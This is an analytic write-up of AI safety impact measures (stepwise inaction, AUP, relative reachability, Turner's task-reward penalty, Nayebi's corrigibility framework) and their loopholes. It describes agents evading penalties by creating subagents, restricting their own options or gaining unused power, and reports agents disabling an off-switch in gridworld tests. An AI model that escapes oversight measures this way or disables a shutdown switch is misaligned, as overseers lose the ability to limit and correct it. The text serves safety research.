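*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* calls a penalty non-indexical if it doesn't refer to the agent's abilities. Armstrong's example is "twenty billion questions", which compares the expected values of a very large number of variables in the current state and the baseline state. If the baseline is inaction since the start, self-restriction makes no difference to this penalty, because neither set of values depends on what the agent could do. But the penalty covers only what changes in the world, so it doesn't stop the agent from acquiring power that it hasn't yet used.

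Relative reachability and AUP are both indexical, since both contain a maximum over the agent's policies. Armstrong nevertheless expects relative reachability to hold up better with the older inaction baseline. Relative reachability penalizes lost abilities, and an agent that restricts itself loses abilities. AUP is also supposed to limit gains, but Armstrong concluded that self-restriction mostly defeats that limit.

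### Rolling out the agent's actual policy

Armstrong notes that using the agent's actual policy in the rollouts closes the gap between the simulated and the real agent, because both then behave the same way after the first action. Armstrong adds that such a rollout in effect becomes an inaction baseline from the moment the agent creates a subagent (another agent that carries on the work). Armstrong doesn't analyze the design further.

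The equivalence holds only if the agent does nothing after creating the subagent. Following its own policy then means doing nothing. When the agent creates the subagent, the penalty compares that action followed by no-ops with no-ops throughout. Later no-ops incur no penalty, so the whole penalty comes from this single comparison with a world where the agent was inactive from that step on. A commenter objected that the stepwise baseline matches the inaction baseline only on the first step. Armstrong answered that the two match here because the agent will take only no-ops from then on.

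The equivalence fails for an agent that keeps working. For the robot that would break the vase after any pause, for example, the penalty for breaking it now is ten times as large under inaction as under its own policy. The circularity also remains, because designers can't assume the agent will do nothing when that depends on a policy they have yet to train.

The change also doesn't close the gap completely. Armstrong's rollouts end by comparing attainable utilities, which still contain the maximum over Π(s), so restricting the agent's options can still change them. To remove the maximum, designers would have to count the auxiliary reward that the agent's own policy collects. That produces the penalty P_π, which has several self-consistent policies.

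### Do inaction rollouts register what happens later?

Krakovna thought the problem was mainly one of delayed effects. A stepwise baseline without rollouts misses all delayed effects, with or without a subagent, so Krakovna saw little point in analyzing that version. With inaction rollouts, the agent is penalized for creating a subagent that later acts to earn an auxiliary reward. The agent avoids this penalty only if the subagent earns none of the auxiliary rewards, which the designers choose.

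There is some mathematical support for this reply. Let W(s) be the discounted auxiliary reward that accrues from state s if the agent does nothing forever, and let rₜ be the auxiliary reward that accrues at step t of the real episode. The difference between the two rollouts at step t, before taking the absolute value, is

δₜ = rₜ + γ·W(sₜ₊₁) − W(sₜ)

In a deterministic world, adding these differences with weights γᵗ cancels every W except the first:

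Σₜ γᵗ·δₜ = Σₜ γᵗ·rₜ − W(s₀)

The right-hand side is what actually accrued minus what would have accrued if the agent had done nothing since the start. The penalty uses |δₜ|, so its discounted total is at least as large as this difference. The agent can't get below this minimum by delaying an effect or leaving it to a subagent, if the auxiliary reward registers the effect. In the winding-road coffee example, careful driving keeps coffee worth 10 in the cup and inaction leaves 1, and the penalties of 0.9 per step add up to the difference of 9.

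The argument holds only if designers count the auxiliary reward collected during the rollout. AUP instead uses the reward the agent could collect, which can give a very different result. Krakovna suggested an auxiliary reward for being in any state other than the one before the subagent existed. Suppose this reward is 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.9 and nothing else in the world moves. The rollout without the subagent then collects 0, and a rollout where the subagent permanently changes the world collects 10. But if the agent could leave the old state with its next move, its attainable utility in that state is already 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the difference shrinks from 10 to 1. With this auxiliary reward, the penalty is also as large for moving a chair as for creating a subagent, and it stops working if the world changes by itself, because the old state then disappears in both rollouts.

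Armstrong answered that the rollouts change what the penalty restricts. For the subagent, a rule against gaining the power to increase the auxiliary rewards becomes a rule against actually increasing them. In Armstrong's words, "attainable utility becomes twenty billion questions." The subagent can still gain power that it doesn't use on those rewards.

Armstrong also argued that penalizing the agent for creating a subagent isn't enough, because designers set the penalty weight so that the agent does something useful, and creating a subagent might be penalized less than any safe way of being useful. Krakovna accepted that this comparison was necessary. She also agreed that an agent could benefit because inaction rollouts penalize it repeatedly, as when a driver is penalized again for every turn of the wheel. In the coffee example the agent has nothing to gain, since the repeated penalties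 add up to the minimum of 9. The total exceeds the minimum only when some steps raise the auxiliary reward and others lower it, because the absolute value keeps those differences from partly cancelling.

Armstrong and Krakovna also disagreed about whether designers would have to define a subagent. Armstrong thought they would and doubted that anyone could. Krakovna replied that designers only need to recognize the state before the subagent existed.

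### Using the task reward as the auxiliary reward

In 2020 Turner instead proposed making the agent's task reward R the only auxiliary reward, an idea that had already appeared in the 2018 version of AUP. The proposal rests on Turner's "catastrophic convergence conjecture", roughly that agents with badly specified goals cause catastrophes because they seek power. An agent seeks power to pursue its own goal, so Turner would measure its ability to pursue that goal. Any increase in the agent's ability to collect R would then show up in the measurement.

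There is an obvious objection. The agent maximizes the penalized reward, not R, so perhaps its ability to collect penalized reward could soar while its ability to collect R stays low. Turner rules this out with an inequality. Let R′ be R minus a penalty that is never negative. For any policy π,

V_R′^π(s) = V_R^π(s) − (expected discounted penalties) ≤ V_R^π(s) ≤ V\*_R(s)

This also holds for the policy that is best under R′, so

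V\*_R(s) ≥ V\*_R′(s)

V\*_R′ cannot exceed V\*_R, so if designers can keep V\*_R low, V\*_R′ stays low as well. But the proof assumes only that the penalty is never negative, so the inequality would hold even for a penalty of zero everywhere. It doesn't show that this penalty keeps V\*_R low. The penalty compares an action with a pause, so if the agent's ability to collect R will rise from 10 to 100 either way, the rise incurs no penalty. V\*_R′ can also rise while V\*_R stays the same, for example from 20 to 100 when V\*_R is 100. And because V\*_R is still a maximum over the policies open to the agent, Armstrong pointed out, an agent able to restrict its own actions can still change it. Turner replied, "I basically agree."

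After several revisions, Turner's penalty for action a was

λ · max(E[V\*_R(s_a)] − E[V\*_R(s_∅)], 0) / (V\*_R(s) − Q\*_R(s, ∅))

where s_a and s_∅ are the states that follow the action and the no-op. The numerator leaves out immediate reward, so the agent can collect reward freely as long as it doesn't become better able to collect more. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, noted that this is safe only if greedy pursuit of immediate reward is safe. The numerator also ignores decreases, because modest policies often involve giving up some ability. The denominator is the loss from pausing once. Turner chose it so that the penalty wouldn't vanish when a single pause makes little difference, as in the off-switch example.

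Dividing by that loss can make the penalty independent of how much reward is at stake. If neither the best action for R nor pausing brings immediate reward, then V\*_R(s) = γ·E[V\*_R(s_a)] and Q\*_R(s, ∅) = γ·E[V\*_R(s_∅)], so the denominator is γ times the numerator and the penalty is λ/γ. In the three-square corridor, the robot's first step incurs a penalty of λ × 0.1/0.09, or about 1.11λ, and the step onto the charger incurs none because it ends the episode. The robot walks to the charger if λ is below 0.81 and otherwise never moves.

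Krakovna's first objection was that this kind of design sets the task reward directly against the penalty. Depending on λ, the agent would either do nothing or optimize the task reward, as the robot in the corridor does. Turner had tested the new penalty only in the off-switch gridworld, where the agent disabled the switch at λ up to 0.125. Under the earlier version, it did so at λ up to 1. Krakovna wanted a test with three possible outcomes: the agent puts a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, puts it there and takes over the world, or does nothing. The designers would have to show that some λ produces the first outcome.

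Another objection was that the new penalty can't prevent side effects even in principle. An agent that breaks a vase is no better able to collect R, so it incurs no penalty. In Krakovna's more serious example, an AI system designing new viruses in a biology laboratory would be penalized for reading textbooks, which make it better at the task, but not for accidentally letting a virus escape. Krakovna also doubted the conjecture, because a pandemic doesn't require anyone to seek power.

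Rohin Shah, also a safety researcher, questioned whether limiting the agent's ability to pursue a different goal protects human interests. People need to remain able to pursue their own goals, and the limit helps with that only if it keeps the agent weak in general. Shah also found it unclear what it would mean to optimize for something without becoming more able to optimize for it. Turner compared this to telling a factory manager to make many paperclips without expanding capacity, and Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines or make the workers stay longer.

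Turner replied that the proposal was meant for superintelligent systems, which would avoid breaking vases for as long as people had power over them, and that it was "wildly inappropriate" for problems like SafeLife. Turner conceded that the equations didn't work as well as hoped, but still thought they closed some loopholes. In a later note on the proposal, Turner also rejects treating a reward function as the agent's goal, and describes reward as something that shapes an agent during training.

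### Agents that create successors

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes successors in its formal model. It defines an agent as corrigible if it lets people correct it and shut it down, and if every agent it creates is also corrigible. In each round, the agent can propose an action and wait for a human to approve it, act without asking, or switch itself off. The agent's reward is a weighted sum of five terms: waiting for approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, a version of AUP, and the task. The weights decrease in that order, with gaps large enough that task reward can't outweigh the safety terms.

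Nayebi proves that, under certain conditions on the weights, an agent that maximizes this sum exactly will always wait for approval, tell the truth and choose the option with the least impact. If the learned rewards or the planning contain errors, a further theorem gives an upper limit on the probability that the agent breaks these rules over several rounds. The result for successors is assumed, because the theorem defines creating a successor so that the successor inherits all five terms. The agent therefore never has to decide whether its successor will be corrigible.

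Without that assumption, designers would need to check each successor. Nayebi proves that no program can do this for every possible agent and environment. A perfect checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, because one can construct an agent that misbehaves exactly when some other program stops running. Checking a limited number of steps is easier, and the paper proposes a test that samples runs. The paper defines a safe agent as one with zero probability of a violation within those steps, but the test passes any agent with an estimated probability below one quarter, so an agent that violates the rules in a tenth of its runs would usually pass.

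The AUP term is

(1/k) · Σᵢ |E[uᵢ | after the no-op] − E[uᵢ | after the action]|

where each of the k auxiliary functions uᵢ gives a state a value from 0 to 1, such as 1 if the off-switch works. The expectations reflect the agent's uncertainty about the state. In the 2025 version, the no-op leaves the world exactly as it was, so the agent can incur a penalty for changes it didn't cause. The workshop version of February 2026 replaces this with the stepwise inaction baseline. Nayebi stresses that what happens during the no-op depends on the environment and not on the agent's policy, so the comparison isn't circular.

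Unlike attainable utility, the formula has no maximum over the agent's policies. One auxiliary function in the 2026 version uses the maximum probability that the agent gets switched off within a set number of steps, but that maximum is over what the environment might do while the agent stays inactive. Restricting the agent's own options therefore doesn't lower the penalty in the way Armstrong describes. Another function registers any change to the agent's five terms or their weights. But the baseline extends only one step ahead, and once a successor is running, its activity is part of what happens when the agent does nothing. The AUP term could therefore miss harm that the successor does later, so preventing that harm depends on the inheritance assumption.

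The theorem for several rounds also needs an agent that cares very little about the future. A mistake in one round has to cost more than everything the agent might gain from it later. Nayebi says that designers can arrange this for discount factors of up to 1/3 by raising the weight on the AUP term. But the three weights above it then have to rise too. If the AUP weight is 1 and the task weight is close to 0, the weights on approval, the off-switch and truthfulness must be at least about 2, 1 and 1. The largest possible reward in a round is then about 5, and the condition becomes

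1 > 2 × 5 × γ/(1 − γ)

which requires γ to be below 1/11. For higher discount factors the paper suggests clipping the rewards. If the same limits apply in every round, however, they also cap the cost of a mistake, and γ must still be below 1/2. Turner and colleagues used 0.996.

The bound on the probability of failure also weakens quickly as rounds are added, because it multiplies the errors by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. At γ = 0.09, ten rounds give a factor of about 2.8 billion. A separate guarantee, that people end up no worse off than if they had shut the agent down at once, requires the task utility to be at its maximum in every round and allows no error. Nayebi called the framework "implementable" in the 2025 version, but wrote in 2026 that the results are not a turn-key solution for current language models.
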